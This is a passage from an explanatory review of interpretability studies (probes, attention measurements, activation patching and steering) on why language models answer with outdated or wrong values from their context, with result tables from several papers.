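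Naveed and colleagues found a similar pattern in document-based systems. They tested their own diagnostic tool, RAGLog, against two coding agents that read the same logs. The F1 score in this table combines the share of flagged stages that were really faulty with the share of faulty stages that the method flagged:

| Method | F1, planted faults | F1, natural faults |
|---|---|---|
| RAGLog | 0.84 | 0.73 |
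| Claude Code | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Codex | 0.82 | 0.52 |

The three methods look about equally good on planted faults, but on natural faults the coding agents did much worse than RAGLog and missed more than half of the faulty stages.

Match sensitivity may also differ between planted and natural faults. "Chris Harrison" in place of a country is an obvious mistake, but an outdated figure or a fact about the wrong company usually looks plausible. A model might repeat a plausible value more often than an obviously wrong one, so 34% may be too low for natural faults.

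## Looking inside the model

In one dialogue from Guo and colleagues, a user prefers visual learning, switches to reading, and later mentions "visual" as an earlier choice that no longer applies. When the user asks for the latest preference, Qwen2.5-7B answers "visual". The answer matches the old preference, but it doesn't show whether the model lost track of "reading" while processing the dialogue or kept it and failed to use it.

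Both cases count as selection failures, but they could need different repairs. If the model still has the value, changing how it selects may be enough, but a lost value has to be supplied again. Researchers who can see a model's internal calculations have tried to tell the two cases apart.

### Probes, attention and replacement

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the model in turn updates these lists. The list for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. The final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt determines the next word.

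A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a hidden state. They give it the states from many prompts, each labeled with the correct value, then test it on new prompts. If it does much better than chance, the states contain information about the value.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. At the position where the answer will appear, a head compares a list of numbers called a query with another list, called a key, at every earlier position. A better match gives the earlier position a larger attention weight, and the head copies more information from it. Researchers can measure these weights directly in an open model. Ghaffari and colleagues proposed that decoys attract GPT-4o's attention, but they could not measure its weights because the model is not open.

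Probes and attention weights only describe what is happening inside a model. To test what causes an answer, researchers use activation patching, which replaces an internal state in one run with the corresponding state from another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt with one internal state copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that state was enough to change it.

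### Current values that the model did not give

Guo and colleagues trained probes on the final hidden states from 1,200 dialogues about meals, music and learning styles. Each probe had to identify the current value among 21 candidates. When the models answered with an old value, the probes gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave the current value only 3.2% to 6.4%.

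The current value was therefore still readable in most of these errors, but the model may have lost it in a minority of them, since the average was 84.8%. The probability, adjusted for prompt length, was also about seven points lower for old-value errors than for correct answers.

Many of these errors may have come from taking the ambiguous "still thinking about" remark as a change of mind, rather than from failing to use the current value. Half of the dialogues contained the remark, and the published error rates imply that at least three-quarters of Qwen's 589 old-value errors came from that half. A model that interpreted the remark this way could still have kept track of the earlier update.

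The attention results differed between the two models. The researchers measured how much attention went to old values as a share of the attention on old and current values together:

old-value share = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher on old-value errors than on correct answers (95% interval 17.9 to 21.0). In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points (−0.5 to 2.8), which could be due to chance. The two models gave the same kind of wrong answer and had similar probe results, but only Qwen's errors came with a clear shift in attention.

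In five models, conflicting updates drew attention towards old values even when the answer was correct, so this shift isn't enough to cause an error either. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) found a related pattern in models that read text from images, which attended to the right evidence almost as much when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly.

### Replacing parts of a failed run

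To test what caused the errors, Guo and colleagues took 120 simple update prompts on which Qwen had failed and wrote a matching prompt for each on which it succeeded. The matching prompt had the same values in the same positions, but assigned the earlier values to variables with other names. The researchers then copied components from the successful run into the failed one, one at a time.

They measured the effect using g, the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one. Recovery is

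R = 100 × (g_replaced − g_failed) / (g_successful − g_failed)

Suppose g is −2 in the failed run and 6 in the successful one. If a replacement raises g to 4, R is 75, and the model now prefers the current value. But if g is −6 in the failed run and 2 in the successful one, a replacement with an R of 70 raises g only to −0.4, and the model still prefers the old value. R therefore measures a change in scores, not the share of answers corrected.

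| Component replaced in Qwen2.5-7B | Mean recovery (R) |
|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5 |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1 |
| Keys of the old values | 49.2 |
| Key of the current value | −21.3 |
| Keys of all the values | 11.1 |

The result for late layers is less informative than it looks, because a late hidden state is close to the output and copying one from a successful run may just copy the answer.

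The result for the old values' keys is more specific, because in the successful run those keys belonged to other variables. Copying them therefore made the old values look less relevant to the question. This is an internal version of the earlier test in which GPT-4o stopped making errors once the old identifiers belonged to a different record. Replacing every key helped less than replacing only the old values' keys, so the recovery figures can't be added together or read as each part's share of the error.

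A replacement can also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence that this happens and a dispute over how common it is.

To find individual attention heads, the researchers used Pythia-160M, a very small model with 144 heads. They used one set of examples to select heads that favoured old values, then removed those heads while the model answered other examples. This corrected 38.4% of 73 old-value errors, while removing random heads from the same layers corrected an average of 8.7%. The selected heads contributed to the errors, but more than 60% of them remained.

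In one of Pythia's attention heads, 57% of the attention to the variable's values went to the current value when the model answered correctly, but only 8% did when it answered with an old value. The information that the head would copy from the current value hardly changed between the two cases, so the head went wrong mainly in where it directed its attention.

Correcting the key of the latest update fixed 92.8% of Pythia's failures if the question came immediately afterwards, but only 8.7% of the same failures if the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first. Over the same stretch, the probe's average probability for the current value fell from 81% to 35%, not far above the 22% that shuffled labels could produce. The current value had therefore partly faded by the time Pythia answered, so "kept but not used" describes its errors less well than it describes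 Qwen's.

### Readable information that the model may not use

A probe can sometimes compute an answer that the model never did. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the correct result of a calculation when the model got it wrong, but the probes may have done the arithmetic themselves. For example, if a model answers 35 to 52 − 27, its hidden state may still contain 52 and 27, and a probe trained on enough examples could learn to compute 25 from them.

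The same doubt applies to the preference dialogues. A hidden state might contain traces of several values and some clues about their order, and the probe may have learned to combine them. Shuffling the labels shows that the probe relied on real information, but not that the model had already identified "reading" as the current preference. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the probe reads the state differently from the model's output layer.

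*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the information a probe detects affects the model's answer. The researchers used a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B and broke the model's hidden states into thousands of features. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most heavily, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features that were on both lists changed 10.5% of the answers on average. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 5.9%, and removing random ones changed 1.0%.

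A probe that fails to find the right value doesn't prove that the model has lost it, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count objects in images and found internal states that changed the answer when replaced, although a probe could read little from them. It also found states from which a probe could read the count, although replacing them no longer affected the answer.

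### Steering the answer

To test whether a model can use the information readable in its hidden state, researchers can steer the model by pushing that state in a chosen direction. Guo and colleagues pushed the final state in the direction their probe associated with the current value and away from the wrong one. This raised the share of correct answers by 35.5 points more than an equally large random push did in Qwen, and by 70.5 points more in Llama.

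The researchers had to know the right answer before they could choose the direction. A strong enough push towards "reading" just before the output could produce "reading" regardless of what caused the error. The result therefore shows that the answer could still be changed, but it doesn't explain why the answer was wrong.

They also used a program to identify the current value from the dialogue, then redirected attention to it from the old values. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 88.6%, even though its wrong answers had not come with a clear excess of attention on old values. Correcting an error by changing attention therefore doesn't show that misplaced attention caused it.

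Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, steered models without using the correct answer. Their prompts paired nouns with tasks and asked which task belonged to one of the nouns. Whenever the probe disagreed with the model, they pushed the model towards the probe's choice. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 points on average, and a random push of the same size corrected fewer errors. Since nobody supplied the answer, the improvement had to come from information in the hidden state. The method also made between 3% and 36% of the correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

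These experiments all used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the search for individual heads used one with 160 million. The experiments can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 failed on the warehouse and software-release logs, where those two models may never have worked out the right item.

### One error label, several internal states

Two wrong answers can receive the same label from a comparison of answers and still look different inside the model. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that set one key to "apple" and another to "banana", with filler after each, and asked for the first key. In a second task, one key received three values in turn and the model had to give the first. The researchers separated errors in which the model gave a wrong word from the list of candidates from errors in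 which it gave something else, such as punctuation. They then trained a probe to find the right word when the model had given a wrong one:

| Task | Filler (tokens) | Wrong candidate, share of errors | Right word found by probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 64% | 74% |
| Two keys | 512 | 97% | 39% |
| First of three values | 256 | 75% | 35% |
| First of three values | 512 | 99% | 12% |

Chance for the probe was about 2%. With more filler, the probe could read the right word much less often, although nearly all the errors became wrong candidates, which by itself might suggest a purer problem of selection. Karim and colleagues conclude that the model had the answer and did not use it. The probe's 74% supports this for the easiest condition, but its 12% with more filler leaves open that the model had lost the word in most cases.

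Their most successful repair, restating the right pairing every 128 tokens, raised the score on a longer version of the two-key task from 0 out of 400 to 399. This doesn't show whether the model had lost the information or failed to use it, because repeating the information would help in either case.

Ravulapalli and colleagues found an even wider range across models. In the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe found the right task in about 32% of errors on average, while picking one of the prompt's eight tasks at random would be right 12.5% of the time. The probe's rate was 65% for one model and below 12.5% for two others. When they changed only which noun they asked about, the probe's choice usually changed too, so it was not just picking out a word in the prompt.

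Their results are hard to reconcile with the 84.8% from the preference dialogues. When a later instruction replaced one of the pairings, the probe did little better than chance in the model they report. Even without updates, it found the right task in only 27.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The two studies used different prompts, and one reports a share of correct choices while the other reports an average probability. The ambiguous remarks in the dialogues may also explain some of the gap. An evaluator can't assume that a model still has the right item just because its wrong answer matches another item from the prompt.

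Researchers can also use internal measurements to check whether an answer came from the prompt or from stored knowledge. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that tests like the one with the edited World War I passage don't separate the source of an answer from the way a model resolves a conflict between sources. They trained probes on prompts in which only one source could supply the answer, then applied them to prompts with planted false facts. The probes agreed only moderately with the labels obtained by matching answers to the expected alternatives (a macro F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81 across three models, where 1 is perfect).

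Either method could be wrong when they disagree. The probe relied partly on surface cues, and its score dropped to 0.72 when the right answer appeared in an unrelated passage. But the probe can be applied when the passage and the model's memory supply the same correct answer, which makes matching impossible. In those cases, it attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage.

### Graphs of answers based on documents

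Most of these experiments used short, artificial prompts. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require several documents to answer. For each answer, they built an attribution graph, a map of how much each token contributed to later ones as the model produced its answer. To calculate these contributions, they replaced parts of Llama-3-8B with simpler approximations and kept its attention weights fixed.

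They compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers on each of three benchmarks, using six measures of the graphs' shape. Correct answers had longer chains of influence, more connections and less concentration around a single token. This comparison doesn't isolate cases where the model had the evidence and failed to use it, because the search may not have returned the evidence for some of the wrong answers. Harder questions could also produce both more errors and different graphs. Because the method takes the attention weights as given, it can't explain why the model attended to one passage instead of another.

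A second set of 667 questions always included both supporting and irrelevant passages. When the answer was correct, the words of the question influenced one another more. When it was wrong, the question had more influence on answer words that also appeared in the retrieved text. Guo, Lin and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand the question before using the documents.

To test that explanation, the researchers strengthened attention among the question's words in the early layers and halved attention to the documents there. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the words the model was generating. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions, which left roughly 256 wrong. This is weak evidence that the pattern caused the errors, because the changes were made together, the study reports no comparison with random changes of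 the same size, and the researchers appear to have tested the changes on the same questions in which they had found the pattern.

One of their examples asks which character a singer plays in the film *Country Strong*. The reference answer is "James Canter", but the model originally answered "Tim McGraw", the singer's name. An evaluator could have listed "Tim McGraw" in advance as the answer expected from a model that stops one hop too early. That diagnosis is more specific than the one provided by the shape of the graph.
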